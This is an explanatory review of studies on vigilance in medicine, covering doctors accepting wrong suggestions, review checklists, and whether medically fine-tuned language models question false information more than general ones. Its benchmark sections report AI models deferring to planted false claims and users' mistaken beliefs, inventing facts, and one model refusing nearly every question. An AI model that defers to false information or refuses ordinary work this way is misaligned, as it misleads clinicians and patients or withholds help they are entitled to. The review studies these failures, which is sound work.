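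### A suggested diagnosis

Doctors often see a patient after someone else has proposed a diagnosis. *Consistency in diagnostic suggestions does not influence the tendency to accept them*, by van den Berge, Mamede and colleagues (2012), measured how well 38 residents resisted wrong suggestions. The residents read eight cases, each with a suggested diagnosis, and had 75 seconds per case to agree or disagree. Half the suggestions were wrong.

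The residents accepted 80% of the correct suggestions. The paper reports that they also accepted 52% of the wrong ones, although its average scores imply about 41%. Even 41% is a poor result, because the residents could probably have solved most of these cases alone. In a pilot study, 15 similar participants diagnosed the same four cases without suggestions and were correct 82% of the time.

The residents did not become more trusting after a run of correct suggestions or more suspicious after a run of wrong ones. Four cases may be too few to change anyone's habits. A doctor checking AI-written notes would see a far longer run, most of it correct.

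More knowledge may not be enough to resist a wrong suggestion. In *Diagnostic Errors Induced by a Wrong a Priori Diagnosis*, a randomised trial with simulated patients, participants who accepted the wrong diagnosis were similar in experience and knowledge to those who corrected it. The researchers recommend questioning the patient systematically, including a few key questions.

Wrong suggestions don't always do harm. *The impact of the framing effect on performance in a simulated emergency* (2025) reports a randomised study in which medical officers received either a misleading or a neutral handover before a simulated anaesthetic emergency. Both groups took about the same time to reach the correct diagnosis. A visibly deteriorating patient may give a doctor more reason to reconsider than a written case does.

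### Checklists and second checks

A checklist is meant to prompt reviewers to look for problems they would otherwise have to notice on their own. In *Development and validation of a checklist for use with automatically generated radiotherapy plans*, Nealon, Court and colleagues (2022) tested one with medical physicists, who review the planned radiation dose before treatment.

Eight experienced physicists each reviewed ten treatment plans in their usual way. Five of the plans contained a planted error, such as treatment aimed at the wrong side of the body. Two weeks later, the physicists reviewed ten more plans with a 90-item checklist. They found 27 of 40 errors (68%) without the checklist and 35 of 40 (88%) with it. The improvement was statistically significant, but everyone used the checklist second, so practice could account for some of the improvement.

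Most of the physicists complained that the checklist was too long, so Nealon and colleagues cut it to 18 items. They then randomly assigned physics residents to work with or without it. The eight without it found 53% of the errors and the six with it found 70%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Several residents had dropped out of the checklist group, and those who stayed may have been more diligent.

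The bigger problem with treating a checklist as a remedy for poor vigilance is that Nealon and colleagues used the same analysis of what could go wrong to write the checklist and to choose the errors. Their trial therefore tests whether a list helps people find errors on that list. A checklist item on whether every laboratory value is possible would probably catch an HbA1c of 71%, but not an eye examination in a CT report. They also did not report how often the physicists raised concerns about sound plans.

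Checklists have done worse at preventing satisfaction of search. *A checklist* (Pal, 2006) reports a chest X-ray study in which a checklist failed to stop radiologists missing further abnormalities. Radiologists who said they would use one were affected more. The researchers suggested that the list may have disrupted their way of searching. Changes to working conditions have also been disappointing. Brady reports that limiting fatigue, time pressure and interruptions had a negligible effect on errors where researchers had studied it.

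Adding different kinds of checks looks more promising, because people with different jobs look for different things and one is likely to expect an error that another overlooks. Nealon and colleagues cite an earlier study of radiotherapy in which physicists' reviews alone caught 63% of errors, while all the checks together, including those by physicians and radiation therapists, caught 97% before they affected a patient.

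### What a model should be compared with

In these experiments, human detection rates range from about 5% for the gorilla in the heart's shadow to about 90% for the suture in the middle of the picture. Saying that a model is "as vigilant as a physician" therefore means little unless both have read the same material for the same purpose.

A physician's purpose in reading a scan can by itself greatly change what they find. Hults and colleagues describe a study of MRI scans from 60 patients with known lesions. Neuroradiologists doing a routine reading missed lesions in 21 of the patients. Two radiologists told to look for that kind of lesion found at least one in an average of 55.5 patients. Comparing a model told to find errors with doctors doing routine work therefore gives the model an unfair advantage.

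The choice of planted error matters as much. A model that objects to a line from *Doctor Who* has passed a test that most physicians also pass. The misplaced eye examination is a better test, because a reader has to think about what a CT scan can show. But matching physicians on it would not be good enough, because they miss nearly four in five such sentences.

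## What does domain fine-tuning change in a model?

Domain fine-tuning now usually improves a model's answers to medical exam questions and can greatly improve its reading of medical images. Its effect on work with patient records is less consistent and depends heavily on the base model. The usual training methods don't directly reward a model for flagging an implausible value, such as an HbA1c of 71%, so a specialised model would have to learn to do this as a by-product.

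### What each method rewards

In continued pretraining, developers adjust the model's parameters to make a quantity called the loss as small as possible:

loss = −Σ log p(word | preceding text)

Here p is the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next, and Σ means adding up over the whole text. (In practice the units are tokens, which may be parts of words.) Suppose a model reaches the HbA1c value in a clinic note and gives 7.1% a probability of 0.1 and 71% a probability of 0.00001. With natural logarithms, the loss for that word is 2.3 if the note has 7.1% and 11.5 if it has 71%.

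Training then makes the model more likely to write whatever the note contained. If a note mistakenly gives an HbA1c of 71%, the model becomes slightly more likely to write 71%. It learns to write "this cannot be right" only from texts where someone wrote something similar.

Supervised fine-tuning uses the same formula but usually counts only the words of the example answer. *CURE-MED* (Onyame, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026), a method for training medical models in 13 languages, uses the loss −log p(reasoning, answer | question). Google also left the prompt out of the loss when it fine-tuned MedGemma, a medical version of the general model Gemma 3, on medical images (*MedGemma Technical Report*, 2025). An impossible value in the question then matters only if the example answer responds to it.

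Reinforcement learning on exam answers can be as simple as giving the model a point for choosing the right option. The CURE-MED reward is more elaborate:

reward = a × correctness + b × language + c × format

The weights a, b and c set how much each part counts. Correctness is a score from 0 to 1 for how well the answer matches a reference answer. Language is 1 if the reply is in the language of the question, and format is 1 if it follows the required layout. If a question contains an impossible value that the reference answer ignores, a reply that points out the error can earn the points for language and format but little for correctness, while a lucky guess can earn all three.

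The trained models improved at what the reward measured. On the researchers' own benchmark, the share of replies in the right language from a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 rose from 25% to 85%, and its accuracy rose from 30% to 54%.

### Do sound premises teach a model not to object?

One hypothesis is that ordinary medical text and exam questions rarely train a model to object that something is wrong, because their premises are nearly always sound. The studies in this section don't test this, since they measure how training changes a model's scores and not how often the training material contains an objection.

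The training data gives some support to the idea that fine-tuning teaches a model to answer questions rather than object to them. About 97% of the medical text questions that Google's developers collected for MedGemma came from exam datasets. The developers then had a larger model write 200,000 more, using the collected questions as examples. Exam writers are supposed to make sure the facts in a case are right, and developers often filter the questions again. Onyame and colleagues removed questions that were ambiguous or lacked information, though these might have taught a model to object.

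Exam data may even reward overlooking a fault. In their survey *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Ren, Fan and colleagues (2026) found that many questions in the MedQA exam set refer to an image that the dataset doesn't include. The answer key still marks one of the options as correct, so a model that pointed out the missing image would get no credit. Ren and colleagues raise this as a problem for testing, but developers also train models on MedQA questions. If the training questions have the same fault, models are learning to answer even when the image is missing.

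Real patient records contain more errors, but a model also trains on the text that follows each error. If nobody noticed the 71%, the note goes on to the treatment plan as if the value were fine, and a model that learns to predict the note learns to do the same.

One could argue that a model that has learned what is normal should assign a low probability to what is abnormal, even if it was never rewarded for objecting. The training loss already measures how improbable the model rates the text it sees, so a model that has seen thousands of HbA1c values should give 71% a tiny probability.

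A small experiment supports part of this reply. *MedLLM* (2026) trained a medical model with only 0.1 billion parameters on preferences, which makes better answers more likely relative to worse ones. The average gap in log-probability between correct and incorrect answers grew from 0.10 to 0.54, so a correct answer went from being about 1.1 times as probable as an incorrect one to about 1.7 times. Accuracy on one exam set rose only from 33.9% to 34.9%, which suggests that training can make wrong answers much less probable relative to correct ones without changing the model's choices much.

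Getting from surprise to an objection is harder. A low probability doesn't distinguish the impossible from the rare, as the example of the man with breast cancer showed. The probability also depends on the task. A well-trained model summarizing a note that gives the HbA1c as 71% should assign a high probability to "71%".

The hypothesis and the reply may both be right, since the reply is mostly about noticing and the hypothesis is mostly about reporting.

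### Early comparisons

Before 2025, the fairest comparisons found little benefit from specialised training. *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2024) compared ten medical language models with the base models they came from. Each model was given its own best prompt, because a prompt that suits the medical model can make its base look worse than it is. On questions about clinical notes, with three worked examples in the prompt, the medical models did significantly better in 26.7% of comparisons and significantly worse in 56.7%.

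Some of the losses had little to do with medicine, because some medical models had apparently become worse at giving an answer in the requested form. On medical knowledge questions without worked examples, the medical models lost 34.8% of comparisons when they could write freely, but only 14.6% when the researchers forced every model to reply with an option letter.

In *Biomedical Large Languages Models Seem Not to Be Superior to Generalist Models* (2024), Dorfner, Dada and colleagues chose tasks that the medical models were unlikely to have trained on. The table shows their results for OpenBioLLM, a medical model, and Llama 3, the general model it was fine-tuned from, at 8 and 70 billion parameters.

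| Task | Llama 3 8B | OpenBioLLM 8B | Llama 3 70B | OpenBioLLM 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 64.3% | 30.0% | 74.6% | 74.1% |
| Cases from *JAMA* | 57.1% | 17.9% | 65.0% | 66.4% |
| Judging whether one clinical statement follows from or contradicts another | 74.1% | 44.9% | 79.4% | 80.9% |
| Answering questions about long patient records | 68.3% | 37.6% | 81.7% | 80.2% |
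| Recognising that a record doesn't contain the answer | 56.3% | 1.6% | 91.7% | 62.9% |

The comparison between the 8-billion-parameter models exaggerates the damage from fine-tuning. Dorfner and colleagues compared OpenBioLLM 8B with the version of Llama 3 that Meta had trained to follow instructions, but Jeong and colleagues list the plain version as the base of OpenBioLLM 8B. The 70-billion-parameter models are properly matched, and the medical one kept up with the general one on everything in the table except recognising missing information.

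That task is the closest of the five to vigilance, because the model has to flag when a question has no answer in the record. Specialised training doesn't always harm this ability. JSL-MedMNX, a medical model built on Mistral 7B, scored 52.3% on the task, against 42.5% for the general Mistral model. Dorfner and colleagues' published version, *Evaluating the effectiveness of biomedical fine-tuning for large language models* (2025), adds that the medical models were more likely to make things up.

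### Better at exams, less predictable with records

Newer specialised models have a better record on exams. In *Tug of Watts* (2026), fine-tuning on medical exam sets raised the average score of Qwen3 14B from 74.7% to 81.0%. Ren and colleagues tested 13 medical models with fewer than 10 billion parameters on eight sets of mostly exam-style questions, and 12 beat their base models on average. The exception, ClinicalGPT-R1, appeared to have faulty weights.

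They then tested the same models on MR-Bench, a benchmark they built from 1,000 real hospital admissions. In one task, the model sees part of a patient's prescription list and chooses what is missing. Some of the wrong options are drugs that would interact dangerously with the right one. In the other task, the model chooses which procedures the patient needed. The table shows five of the models.

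| Specialised model | Base model | Exam-style average, base → specialised | MR-Bench average, base → specialised |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 4B | Gemma 3 4B | 44.0% → 51.6% | 37.1% → 26.9% |
| m1 7B | Qwen2.5 7B | 54.6% → 59.8% | 40.4% → 39.1% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1 7B | Qwen2.5 7B | 54.6% → 58.4% | 40.4% → 41.0% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | 51.5% → 57.8% | 28.5% → 37.3% |
| MedS³ 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | 51.5% → 58.5% | 28.5% → 43.3% |

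MedGemma gained almost eight points on the exam-style questions but lost ten on the hospital records, mostly in choosing procedures. The small drop for m1 could be due to chance. All nine medical models built on Llama scored higher than Llama on the records, but Llama started far behind Qwen2.5, and most of the nine ended up close to Qwen2.5's score. No specialised model scored higher on the records than Qwen3 8B, a newer general model that reached 43.6% without any medical fine-tuning.

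*Investigating LLM Capabilities on Long Context Comprehension for Clinical Question Answering* (2025) also found no significant difference between HuatuoGPT-o1 7B and Qwen2.5 7B on open-ended questions about patient records.

MR-Bench is closer to clinical work than an exam is, but it also rewards accepting what is in the record. Its correct answers are the drugs and procedures that patients received, so a model would lose marks for correcting a doctor's mistake.

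### Continued pretraining in 2026

Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap*, isolated the effect of continued pretraining more cleanly. They filtered 7.3 million medical documents from German web pages and trained three general models on them. Average scores on German medical questions rose by 6.6 percentage points for Mistral 7B and 5.8 for Qwen2.5 7B, but only 1.6 for a Mistral model with 24 billion parameters.

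The training also weakened the models' ability to follow instructions, so the researchers merged each trained model with its original by blending their parameters. They had GPT-4.1-mini compare answers to open-ended medical questions. The merged Qwen2.5 won 66% of its comparisons with its base model. At 24 billion parameters, the base model won more often than the merged one. The merging method could be at fault, but a simpler explanation would be that larger general models already know most of what the medical text contains.

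In *Do Clinical Question Answering Systems Really Need Specialised Medical Fine Tuning?*, Ray, Kashyap and colleagues (2026) call the belief in specialised medical models a "specialisation fallacy". They leave a model's parameters unchanged and adjust its internal activity while it answers, pushing it towards the patterns they had recorded for correct answers. Accuracy rose from 79% to 84% for Gemma 3 27B, and from 81% to 85% for PubMedBERT, an older medical model.

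This supports their method but doesn't show that medical training is useless. None of the comparisons is a matched pair, and without the adjustment the medical models scored slightly higher (78% to 81%) than the general ones (73% to 79%). With only 216 true-or-false test questions, a gap of a few points in either direction is weak evidence.

### The strongest case for specialised training

The best evidence in favour comes from MedGemma, because Google's developers compared it with Gemma 3 on many tasks. At 27 billion parameters, MedGemma scored 87.7% on MedQA, against 74.9% for Gemma 3. Training may not explain the whole gap, because the report says that MedGemma used extra computation when answering and doesn't say the same of Gemma 3. On MedXpertQA, a harder set that the developers kept out of training, MedGemma scored 25.7% and Gemma 3 scored 15.7%.

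MedGemma also did better than Gemma 3 in simulated consultations, where the model questions a patient, orders tests and makes a diagnosis. On 200 cases derived from hospital records, it was right 46.0% of the time, compared with 35.2% for Gemma 3. Exam technique is a less likely explanation for this gain, because the model has to decide what to find out. However, the specialisation lowered its score on a general knowledge test from 67.5% to 60.2%.

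The largest gains were on images. MedGemma 4B graded diabetic eye disease correctly in 64.9% of photographs, compared with 14.4% for Gemma 3 4B. On microscope images of tissue, MedGemma 4B scored 69.8%, Gemma 3 4B scored 37.1%, and the much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 42.7%. In *MEDLAYXPLAIN* (2026), a test of explaining medical images, MedGemma 27B scored 67.2, ahead of the newer general models GPT-5.5 (60.6) and Claude Opus 4.7 (64.1) but behind Gemini 2.5 Flash (70.6).

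General models have probably seen far fewer labelled medical images than medical texts, which would explain why the training helped more here. A model cannot notice an abnormality it cannot see, so this is progress towards vigilance. But these tests name the possible conditions or ask for a diagnosis, which is more like asking a radiologist to search for nodules than checking whether they happen to notice a breast mass. The developers also chose many of the CT and MRI training slices because the radiologist's report linked them to an abnormality. This may help the model learn those abnormalities, but it gives it less practice with the range of normal anatomy.

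Reinforcement learning produced another large gain when the reward was based on patient records. The developers trained MedGemma 27B on about 10,000 questions about 42 simulated patients, and its accuracy on new patients rose from 86.3% to 93.6%. It improved most on questions that required combining several linked entries. Senior physicians have an advantage in the same kind of task when they look for errors. But the developers rewarded MedGemma for answers that agreed with the record, and they treated every record as true.

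### Knowledge, reasoning or style?

A higher exam score can come from knowing more facts, reasoning better with the same facts, or answering in a more suitable way. In *Disentangling Knowledge and Reasoning in Medical Large Language Models*, Thapa, Wu and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the first two. They trained a classifier to sort questions from 11 benchmarks, and it labeled only 32.8% as relying heavily on reasoning. Its labels matched those of experts 81% of the time, so the division is rough.

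They then trained Llama 3.1 8B on several sets of medical questions, after removing known overlaps with the tests. Some public training sets contain test questions, which may have inflated some of the exam gains that others report.

| Llama 3.1 8B | Knowledge questions | Reasoning questions |
|---|---|---|
| Answering directly | 48.4% | 36.0% |
| With a prompt to reason step by step | 56.9% | 40.7% |
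| Fine-tuned on HuatuoGPT-o1's examples | 56.6% | 42.1% |
| Fine-tuned on a set called m23k | 60.5% | 47.1% |
| The same, followed by reinforcement learning | 63.6% | 49.0% |

Asking the model to reason step by step worked about as well as fine-tuning it on the HuatuoGPT-o1 examples, so that fine-tuning seems mainly to have taught the model to use what it already had. Fine-tuning on the m23k set, which contains much longer worked reasoning from the general model DeepSeek-R1, produced gains beyond those from the prompt. The gains were much smaller when the same questions and answers were used without the worked reasoning. Reinforcement learning then improved performance on both kinds of question.

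Reinforcement learning also seems to help a model recover from a wrong start. Thapa and colleagues began each model's reply with a wrong answer and an admission of doubt, then let the model continue. This lowered HuatuoGPT-o1's overall accuracy from 51.9% to 32.6% when it had supervised fine-tuning alone, but only from 52.9% to 45.2% when it also had reinforcement learning. MedReason, another medical model, fell from 50.4% to 24.4%, a larger drop than untuned Llama's. Reinforcement learning may help because a model that makes a mistake is rewarded only if it recovers, whereas supervised examples mostly show successful reasoning.

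Fine-tuning clearly changes a model's style. Doll and colleagues found that their 7-billion-parameter models left out less but became wordier, which they attribute to wordy training text. The merged Mistral model mixed languages in 207 of 216 answers, up from 12. Google's developers fine-tuned MedGemma further on four tasks and found that only writing chest X-ray reports strictly required supervised fine-tuning, because the model had to learn the radiologists' reporting style.

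Fine-tuning changes more than style. Doll and colleagues also found that the merged 7-billion-parameter models gave far fewer overconfident or contradictory answers, although they used another model, GPT-4.1, to count them. When Google's developers fine-tuned MedGemma 4B to classify tissue in microscope images, its score rose from 32.8 to 94.5 out of 100, which a change of style could not explain.

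For text, domain fine-tuning may not even improve a model's vocabulary. *DocTalk* (2026) measured how well the medical concepts in models' answers matched those in reference answers. Llama 3.1 8B, a general model, scored 0.23 out of 1, and two medical models of the same size scored between 0.20 and 0.22.

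## Do specialised models question false information more often than general ones?

Specialised models probably don't question false information more often than general ones. In most comparisons, medical models accept it at least as often as general models do. Many of these comparisons put the medical models at a disadvantage, though, because the general models are also larger, newer or better at following instructions. When researchers compared a medical model with its own base model, medical training sometimes helped and sometimes hurt.

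### False advice in hospital notes

Mahmud Omar and colleagues ran the largest experiment, which *The Lancet Digital Health* published in 2026. *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation* describes their materials. Two physicians added one invented recommendation to each of a set of real discharge notes, which hospitals write when a patient goes home. Physicians also selected 140 examples of health misinformation from public forums and checked a set of realistic invented cases. The researchers then ran 20 models more than 3.4 million times. (Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, the announcement from the researchers' own institution, gives nine models and more than a million prompts.)

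With neutral wording, the models accepted the false claim in 50,108 of 158,000 runs (31.7%), according to ConsultantLive's *Mapping Medical Misinformation Risks in the Age of Generative AI*. The rate was 46.1% for the discharge notes and 8.9% for the forum posts, according to Dennstädt's *Medical False Statements*.

Eyal Klang, one of the senior researchers, concludes that the way a claim is written affects these models more than whether it is correct. The gap between notes and forum posts is weak evidence for this, because the two sets contained different claims. The forum posts included a claim about rectal garlic, and the models' training data may contain many debunkings of it. The invented advice in the discharge notes was milder, such as drinking cold milk for bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus, or dissolving a laxative in hot water to activate its ingredients.

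Better evidence comes from changing the wording around the same claim. Models accepted the claim 32% of the time without any added endorsement. That fell to about one in eight when the prompt added that many people supported the claim, and rose only slightly, to 35%, when it added that a senior clinician endorsed it.

Accounts of the experiment differ on how badly the medical models did. A summary from *The Lancet* that appears in University of Nebraska Medical Center's *Large language models and misinformation* describes them as "consistently worse" than the general models, while Science-Based Medicine has only "often". Neither gives an average for each group. The individual results are mixed:

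- GPT-4o, a large general model, accepted 10.6% of the false claims.
- Gemma 3 4B, a small general model and the base of MedGemma 4B, accepted up to 64%.
- MediPhi, a medical model, accepted none, but only because it refused to answer almost everything.
- gpt-oss-20B, a mid-sized general model, had the lowest rate of any model that was usable in practice.

A very high rate therefore doesn't require medical training, and a rate of zero doesn't require vigilance.

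The experiment also tested whether models could detect false claims when asked to look for them. A typical neutral prompt told the model to review a recommendation and indicate whether it contained anything medically incorrect. The models accepted nearly half of the false recommendations in discharge notes even when asked to check them, so they would probably accept more while summarising the same notes. But every case contained a false claim, and the models could only accept or reject it, so a model that rejected everything would have had a perfect score. Science-Based Medicine points out that the researchers could not distinguish real checking from cautious refusal.

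### One false sentence in an exam question

MedMisBench, the test that adds a false sentence to exam questions, is closer to unprompted detection because its standard prompt contains no warning that the sentence may be false. In one example from Zhou and colleagues, the false sentence describes an invented hospital protocol for sepsis that requires an antibiotic before a confirmatory scan.

They tested one medical model, MedGemma 27B, and two general models of about the same size.

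| | MedGemma 27B | Gemma 4 26B | Qwen3.6 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the original questions | 49.7% | 68.6% | 47.0% |
| Accuracy with one false sentence added | 22.2% | 30.6% | 27.1% |
| Correct answers abandoned | 65.1% | 59.4% | 65.1% |
| Correct answers abandoned for the option that the false sentence supported | 46.0% | 54.7% | 44.8% |
| Correct answers abandoned when every option had a supporting sentence | 52.0% | 31.7% | 41.1% |

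MedGemma abandoned slightly more correct answers than Gemma 4 and the same share as Qwen3.6. MedGemma is built on the older Gemma 3, so the difference between it and Gemma 4 could come from general progress between generations rather than from medical training.

The false sentence also seems to have persuaded MedGemma less often than it persuaded Gemma 4. When MedGemma changed a correct answer, 29% of its new answers were options that the false sentence did not support, compared with 8% for Gemma 4. Any extra text may have been enough to change MedGemma's answers.

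Another reason to suspect that the test did not suit MedGemma is that it scored only 55.7% on the MedQA questions before Zhou and colleagues added anything false. Its developers reported 87.7% on MedQA in the *MedGemma Technical Report*. Zhou and colleagues used only about a quarter of the MedQA questions, but these were not unusually hard, since GPT-5.4 answered 93.2% of them correctly. MedGemma may have needed a different prompt or the extra computation its developers allowed. Qwen3.6 also scored suspiciously low, at 56.9%.

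MedGemma's clearest disadvantage appeared when every option came with a supporting sentence, true for the correct option and false for the others. Average accuracy across all 11 model configurations hardly changed, from 71.1% to 70.5%, but MedGemma's fell from 49.7% to 36.7%. It also switched away from a larger share of its correct answers than any other model. The drop could mean that MedGemma is poor at weighing conflicting claims, which is an important part of vigilance, but it could also mean that extra text easily disrupts its answers.

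As in Omar's experiment, the apparent source of a claim mattered. The models abandoned an average of 18.5% of their correct answers when the false sentence came from a patient, and 69.5% when it came from a guideline, discharge note or hospital protocol. For MedGemma the figures were 38.0% and 80.9%, and for Gemma 4 they were 23.2% and 80.6%. Despite its medical training, MedGemma was no better than Gemma 4 at resisting false claims from clinical documents. The two were also nearly equal on false numerical thresholds and reference ranges, the closest thing in the test to an impossible HbA1c, where MedGemma abandoned 69.3% of its correct answers and Gemma 4 abandoned 68.7%.

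Some of this deference may be reasonable, since hospitals do have local protocols and a good doctor would not ignore them all. A panel of clinicians, clinical students and researchers reviewed 89 of the questions and judged the added sentence clearly false in only 73% of them.

General ability doesn't guarantee resistance to false statements either. When Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite went from minimal to more reasoning, its accuracy on the original questions rose from 71.0% to 77.6%, but the share of correct answers it abandoned after reading a false sentence also rose, from 37.5% to 54.0%. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 became slightly more resistant with more reasoning. A warning that the added text might be false reduced the share of abandoned answers by 10 to 14 percentage points in three general models, so models seem to abandon answers partly because they don't question added text by default.

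### Images that don't match the question

The largest differences between medical and general models come from questions about images. Cao and Peng (2026), in *Benchmarking VLM Medical Hallucination across 5 Modalities*, tested ten models on 1,000 questions about CT scans, MRI scans, chest X-rays, electrocardiograms and microscope images. They divided the questions equally into four types:

- ordinary questions about the image
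- questions paired with the wrong kind of image, as if someone asked about a brain scan and attached an electrocardiogram
- questions that quietly assume something the image does not support
- questions that come with an explicit false claim

The table shows the percentage that seven of the models answered correctly.

| Model | Ordinary | Wrong image | False premise | False claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
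| LLaVA-1.5 7B (general) | 42.8 | 48.8 | 52.0 | 17.6 |
| LLaVA-Med 7B (medical) | 22.8 | 4.4 | 0.0 | 2.8 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B (general) | 55.6 | 80.8 | 20.0 | 3.6 |
| Qwen3-VL 4B (general) | 64.8 | 97.6 | 74.8 | 19.6 |
| MedGemma 4B (medical) | 51.2 | 52.4 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| MedGemma 27B (medical) | 51.2 | 86.0 | 70.0 | 21.2 |
| GPT-4o (general) | 64.0 | 99.2 | 83.2 | 34.4 |

Cao and Peng compare two medical models with general ones, LLaVA-Med with LLaVA-1.5 and MedGemma 4B with Qwen3-VL 4B. The general model did better in both comparisons on every kind of image, and Cao and Peng suggest that medical fine-tuning may create "an illusion of progress". However, they matched the models by size rather than by base model. LLaVA-Med also did poorly without misleading information, answering fewer than a quarter of the ordinary questions correctly.

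MedGemma 4B and MedGemma 27B had exactly the same score on ordinary questions, with about half correct, but the 4B model caught only 6 of the 250 false premises while the 27B model caught 175. A model's score on ordinary medical questions can therefore be almost useless for predicting whether it will question a false premise. Medical training also didn't prevent the larger model from catching most of the false premises.

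General models can have the same weakness. Qwen2-VL 7B read ordinary images slightly better than either MedGemma model, but it caught only 20% of the false premises. Its successor, Qwen3-VL, caught 74.8% with about half as many parameters. The difference in catch rate between these two generations was larger than the difference between MedGemma 27B and any of the newer general models.

This test has an advantage over Omar's, because a model that objected to everything would fail the ordinary questions. But the questions were multiple choice, so a model presumably only had to choose an option that identified the false premise, which is easier than raising the problem unprompted. Even so, the best model, Qwen3-VL 8B, resisted only 38% of the explicit false claims.

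Cao and Peng also ranked the models on each of the 20 combinations of image type and question type. MedGemma 27B's average rank did not differ significantly from those of the leading general models. But a comparison of ranks across 20 categories could easily miss a real difference, and Qwen3-VL 8B answered 72.9% of all questions correctly, compared with 57.1% for MedGemma 27B.

### Making things up and admitting doubt

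A related weakness is hallucination, in which a model produces false or unsupported statements of its own. *Hallucination in Medical Imaging AI* (2026), a review, reports that the median general model gave hallucination-free answers 76.6% of the time, and the median medical model 51.3%. The experiment behind these figures compared seven general models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, with only four medical ones.

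The review argues that the gap doesn't reflect a difference in overall performance. On a more general measure, the medical models scored 88.7% and the general ones 85.2%, a difference that was not statistically significant. This reasonably answers the suspicion that the medical models were simply weaker, but a non-significant difference is not good evidence that two groups are equal.

The review's explanation is that fine-tuning on narrow clinical text gives a model strong expectations about what it will find, while broader training leaves it better at judging its own uncertainty. Strong expectations should help a model notice false information, but they can also lead it to fill a gap with whatever usually goes there. The comparison doesn't test either possibility, and a model that invents facts may still be good at questioning false information it is given.

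*CLINIC* (Ghosh, Sridhar and colleagues, 2025) tested how models respond to false information more directly, in 15 languages. Some questions were deliberate nonsense about healthcare, some came with a confident but wrong suggestion, and some had no correct option except "none of the above". The three medical models generally did worse than the large general models, but Phi-4-mini, a small general model, scored lowest.

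The medical and general models were also instructed to decline to answer when unsure. In Russian, Vietnamese and Bengali, the medical models had honesty scores of 40% to 42%, while three small general models scored between 71% and 91%. Size can't explain this result, because one of the medical models, OpenBioLLM 8B, had 8 billion parameters and two of the general models had 3 billion or fewer. Poor instruction-following might explain it, since medical training may have taught the models to ignore the instruction to decline. The honesty score also rewards declining without penalising a model for declining questions it could have answered.

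The medical models scored about the same as the general ones for sycophancy. Ghosh and colleagues compared each reply with a factual answer and with one that accepted the user's mistaken belief, then scored how much closer the reply was to the factual answer. In widely spoken languages such as English and Spanish, the medical models scored 0.017 to 0.033, the small general models 0.008 to 0.031, and GPT-4o-mini 0.031. These differences are too small to show whether medical training affects sycophancy.

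### Comparing models with their own bases

The models tested in *Medical large language models are easily distracted* (Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues, 2025) included two medical models and the base model of each. The researchers added an irrelevant remark to each MedQA exam question, using a medical term from one of the wrong options.

Some remarks used the term in a non-medical sense. In a question about a boy with a viral infection, the patient jokes that a mystery novel has a plot as twisted as single-stranded DNA. GPT-4o treated this as a hint and chose a virus with single-stranded DNA. Other remarks said that someone else had the condition. In a question about a drunk man, his aunt mentions a friend who carries candy because of low blood sugar, and GPT-4o diagnosed the man with low blood sugar.

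Accuracy fell by up to 17.9%. For remarks with a non-medical meaning, the average fall was 10.9% for general open-source models, 10.0% for medical ones and 3.8% for proprietary ones. For remarks about someone else, it was 10.6%, 9.0% and 3.7%. Medical fine-tuning made no statistically significant difference overall (p = 0.683 for the first kind of remark and 0.550 for the second). If fine-tuning had no effect, differences at least this large would appear by chance more than half the time.

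The two matched pairs had different results, which the average does not show. Meerkat and UltraMedical are both medical versions of Llama 3 8B, and both beat it on the ordinary exam questions. Meerkat was also significantly better than Llama at ignoring the remarks, while UltraMedical seemed somewhat worse. The table also includes two matched pairs from Dorfner and colleagues' test of recognising missing information.

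| Medical model | Base model | Task | Result of medical training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meerkat 8B | Llama 3 8B | Ignore a medical term with a non-medical meaning | Better (p = 0.044) |
| Meerkat 8B | Llama 3 8B | Ignore someone else's condition | Better (p = 0.002) |
| UltraMedical 8B | Llama 3 8B | Ignore a medical term with a non-medical meaning | Worse, not significant (p = 0.157) |
| UltraMedical 8B | Llama 3 8B | Ignore someone else's condition | Worse, not significant (p = 0.139) |
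| JSL-MedMNX | Mistral 7B | Recognise missing information | Better (42.5% → 52.3%) |
| OpenBioLLM 70B | Llama 3 70B | Recognise missing information | Worse (91.7% → 62.9%) |

Meerkat's result for remarks about someone else is the more convincing of its two, because the other has a p-value of 0.044, only just below the usual threshold of 0.05. With four comparisons, there is a fair chance that one falls below that threshold by luck.

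Vishwanath and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may fit models too closely to specific tasks and make them more susceptible to irrelevant details. This might be true of UltraMedical, but it is hard to reconcile with Meerkat's results. Both models started as Llama 3 8B, so the difference between them probably comes from their training data and methods. Medical fine-tuning may vary too much to have a single effect on how often models question false information.

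None of the tasks in the table involves false information. The friend with low blood sugar may be real, and the right response is to leave her out of the diagnosis. The tasks are still relevant, because a vigilant reader needs to know which details matter, and a model that treats every stray remark as a clue would raise many false alarms. But a model could become better at ignoring odd details and, for the same reason, worse at reporting those that are probably errors, such as an HbA1c of 71%.

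### Are the comparisons unfair to medical models?

A developer of medical models could object that most of these experiments show only that models do badly when they are small, old or poor at following instructions. Much of this objection is right.

A model's size clearly affects how often it accepts false information. In Omar's experiment, models with fewer than 10 billion parameters accepted more than 45% of the false claims on average, while those with more than 30 billion typically accepted less than 25%. Most of the medical models above have between 4 and 27 billion parameters, and the models they were compared with include some of the largest in the world. Vishwanath and colleagues also found that models with higher scores on the original exam questions were less distractible, with exam scores accounting for about half of the variation between models. Comparing a medical model with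 GPT-4o therefore mostly means comparing a weak model with a strong one.

But size doesn't explain everything. Qwen3-VL 4B did better than MedGemma 27B on three of Cao and Peng's four types of question, and the small general models in *CLINIC* were more likely to express doubt than larger medical ones.

Much of the remaining gap between medical and general models may be due to the age of the medical models' bases. The jump from Qwen2-VL to Qwen3-VL shows how quickly general models can improve at catching false premises. A medical model keeps many of its base model's weaknesses, and a newer general model may be available by the time the medical model is released. This lag is a disadvantage of specialising, but it isn't evidence that medical training makes a model worse at catching false premises.

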